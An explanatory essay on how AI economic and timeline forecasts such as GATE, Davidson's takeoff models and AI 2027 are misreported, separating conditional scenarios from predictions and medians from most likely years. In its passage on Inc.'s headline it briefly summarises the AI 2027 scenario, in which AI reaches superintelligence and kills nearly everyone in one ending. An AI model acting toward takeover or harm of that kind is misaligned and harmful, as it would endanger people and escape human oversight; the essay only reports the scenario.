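Benzell said that a model can be useful for prediction or for planning around scenarios. Before the detailed discussion of GATE, he gave it a 90 percent chance of being useful for planning. A reader can therefore reject the 23 percent as a prediction and still use the model for planning.

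*On not feeling the AGI* reports GATE's default result of roughly 30 percent extra growth a year, mentions the missing frictions, and notes that the GATE paper acknowledges them. Epoch AI was less careful in its own announcement, which said GATE "shows how AI scaling and automation will impact growth" and "predicts" growth of 30 percent a year. Elsewhere, Epoch AI calls the results conditional and says the model will probably make poor predictions close to full automation and afterwards.

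People who cite GATE and Davidson as two models that agree should know that Epoch AI based GATE's account of how automation spreads partly on Davidson's work.

Commentators also compare conditional scenarios with forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.71 percent over ten years with scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek in which output grows by as much as 18 percent a year. Ten years of 18 percent growth would make the economy about five times as large. But Acemoglu is forecasting, while Korinek is working out what would follow from certain assumptions, which he may think unlikely. The article handles this well by examining which assumptions hold in the real economy.

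### "Exactly how big"

When Davidson and Houlden published their 2025 paper on software intelligence explosions, Davidson described it as forecasting "exactly how big" such an explosion would be. A forum reader objected that the paper had far more statistics and formality than its thin evidence could support, and saw no evidence in it about the limits of software, which determine how large an explosion could be. The reader worried that people making important decisions would not spend hours on the paper and would overestimate the evidence behind its headline.

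Davidson agreed about the word "exactly" and removed it from the top of the paper. He had used it to contrast the paper with an earlier one, which argued that progress could accelerate but did not estimate by how much. He thought he might also have been unconsciously imitating the first tweet about *AI 2027*, which asked how, "exactly", AI could take over.

He defended the rest. The paper was already labeled a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and reviewers had told him that an earlier draft had too many caveats. The equations and simulations let other people change the assumptions and see the results. He also pointed to some evidence on limits, including estimates of how far software could improve beyond human learning, though he conceded that some of these were experts' guesses. He added a statement that the analysis was "necessarily speculative" and a warning that the limits remained a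 massive uncertainty.

Another reader compared the paper to calculating a square's area to ten digits when its side is known only to within 10 percent. Davidson replied that he had not claimed such precision, and his main table rounds its results.

The first reader had the stronger point about limits. The model sampled the distance to the limits of software from a range of 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, so no simulated explosion could exceed 16 years' worth, whatever the other inputs. Removing the simulations would not have fixed this. Putting that range next to the headline probability would have shown readers how much the probability depends on a guess.

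### The title of *AI 2027*

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting *AI 2027* in early 2024, 2027 was his median date for AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. By the time they published it in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so neither thought such AI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. Moving the scenario to 2028, or halving the speed of its takeoff, would have meant a lot of rewriting. A footnote in the scenario gave Kokotajlo's later median. Another explanation, from a forum discussion, was that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee.

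The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 15 percent to 2027, 14 percent to 2028, 12 percent to 2029 and 10 percent to 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and the forecaster gives an 85 percent chance that 2027 is wrong.

News reports missed this distinction when the AI Futures Project published a new model. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others had compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new model's output when every input is set to its median, which can differ from the median date. *The Washington Post* also compared the old year with Kokotajlo's new medians. His median in January 2026 was December 2030. Comparing that date with 2027 makes his forecast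 appear to slip by about three and a half years, but his median had moved by only about two and a half years from 2028, if both years are taken to mean mid-year. Later updates brought his dates forward again.

The authors also objected that reporters had mistaken the default output of the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's inputs. They accepted some responsibility because they had not prominently reported their old medians or their new most likely year. They changed the website's default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

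*Inc.* also got the milestone wrong. Its headline said the expert had predicted "AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, AI reaches superintelligence in 2027 and kills nearly everyone in 2030, but only in one of the two endings.

### Why the same mistakes recur

Modellers often put a number in one place and its conditions in another, as Davidson did with the 2100 condition and Kokotajlo's team did with his median. People who retell the result then shorten "cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate" to "jobs". Modellers could prevent much of this by writing a short version for others to copy. Davidson's might be: "AI could go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it in about three years, or anywhere from ten months to twelve years, if it gets there this century."

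Critics cause confusion when they use slow adoption as evidence against a forecast of what AI could do. But some objections that resemble this mistake are sound. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023* lists copyright lawsuits, union negotiations and lobbying among the possible delays, and warns that they would restrict training data, which could slow the growth of AI's abilities as well as its use.

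Readers also mistake a median for a plan. *The Guardian*'s headline said that an AI expert "delays timeline", as if his forecast were a project schedule. A government could make the same mistake when preparing for AI. If it needed three years to prepare after AI reached the 20 percent milestone, it would be too late in about half of Davidson's simulations. To be ready in nine out of ten, it would have to finish within about ten months.

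Some readers dismiss a model because its condition is unrealistic. One commenter saw no point in a GATE report that assumes AI causes no catastrophe, since they thought catastrophe was the outcome most worth studying. Another replied that studying a simpler, better-understood scenario can teach lessons that apply outside it. The reply is right as long as the modeller shows which results would still hold if the condition failed. Epoch AI weakened its case by announcing the growth figure as a prediction.

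### Questions to ask of a headline duration

The abstract of Davidson and colleagues' paper on automating AI research includes the phrase "a singularity within six years", which is easy to quote on its own. The table applies six questions to this phrase.

| Question | Answer for "a singularity within six years" |
|---|---|
| What starts the clock, and has it happened? | AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. This has not happened, because people still direct the research at AI companies. |
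| What stops the clock? | Output becomes infinite. That cannot literally happen, so the useful claim is that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. |
| Is it about what AI could do or what it does? | What it does. The 5 percent is work that AI has taken over, not work it could take over. |
| Is it one run, a median or a personal forecast? | One simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress. The abstract gives no range. |
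| What else has to hold? | The trends have to continue, and AI has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough to overcome bottlenecks. |
| Which way would missing factors move it? | Slow adoption would lengthen it by delaying the money for more research. A sudden jump in AI's abilities would shorten it. |

With these answers, the headline becomes "If AI did all software research and 5 percent of other work, growth in one simple simulation would run away within six years." Someone who reads the short version in 2026 and expects a singularity by 2032 is counting from too early a date. The six years start only when AI meets those conditions, which may never happen. If it meets them in 2030, the six years end in 2036.
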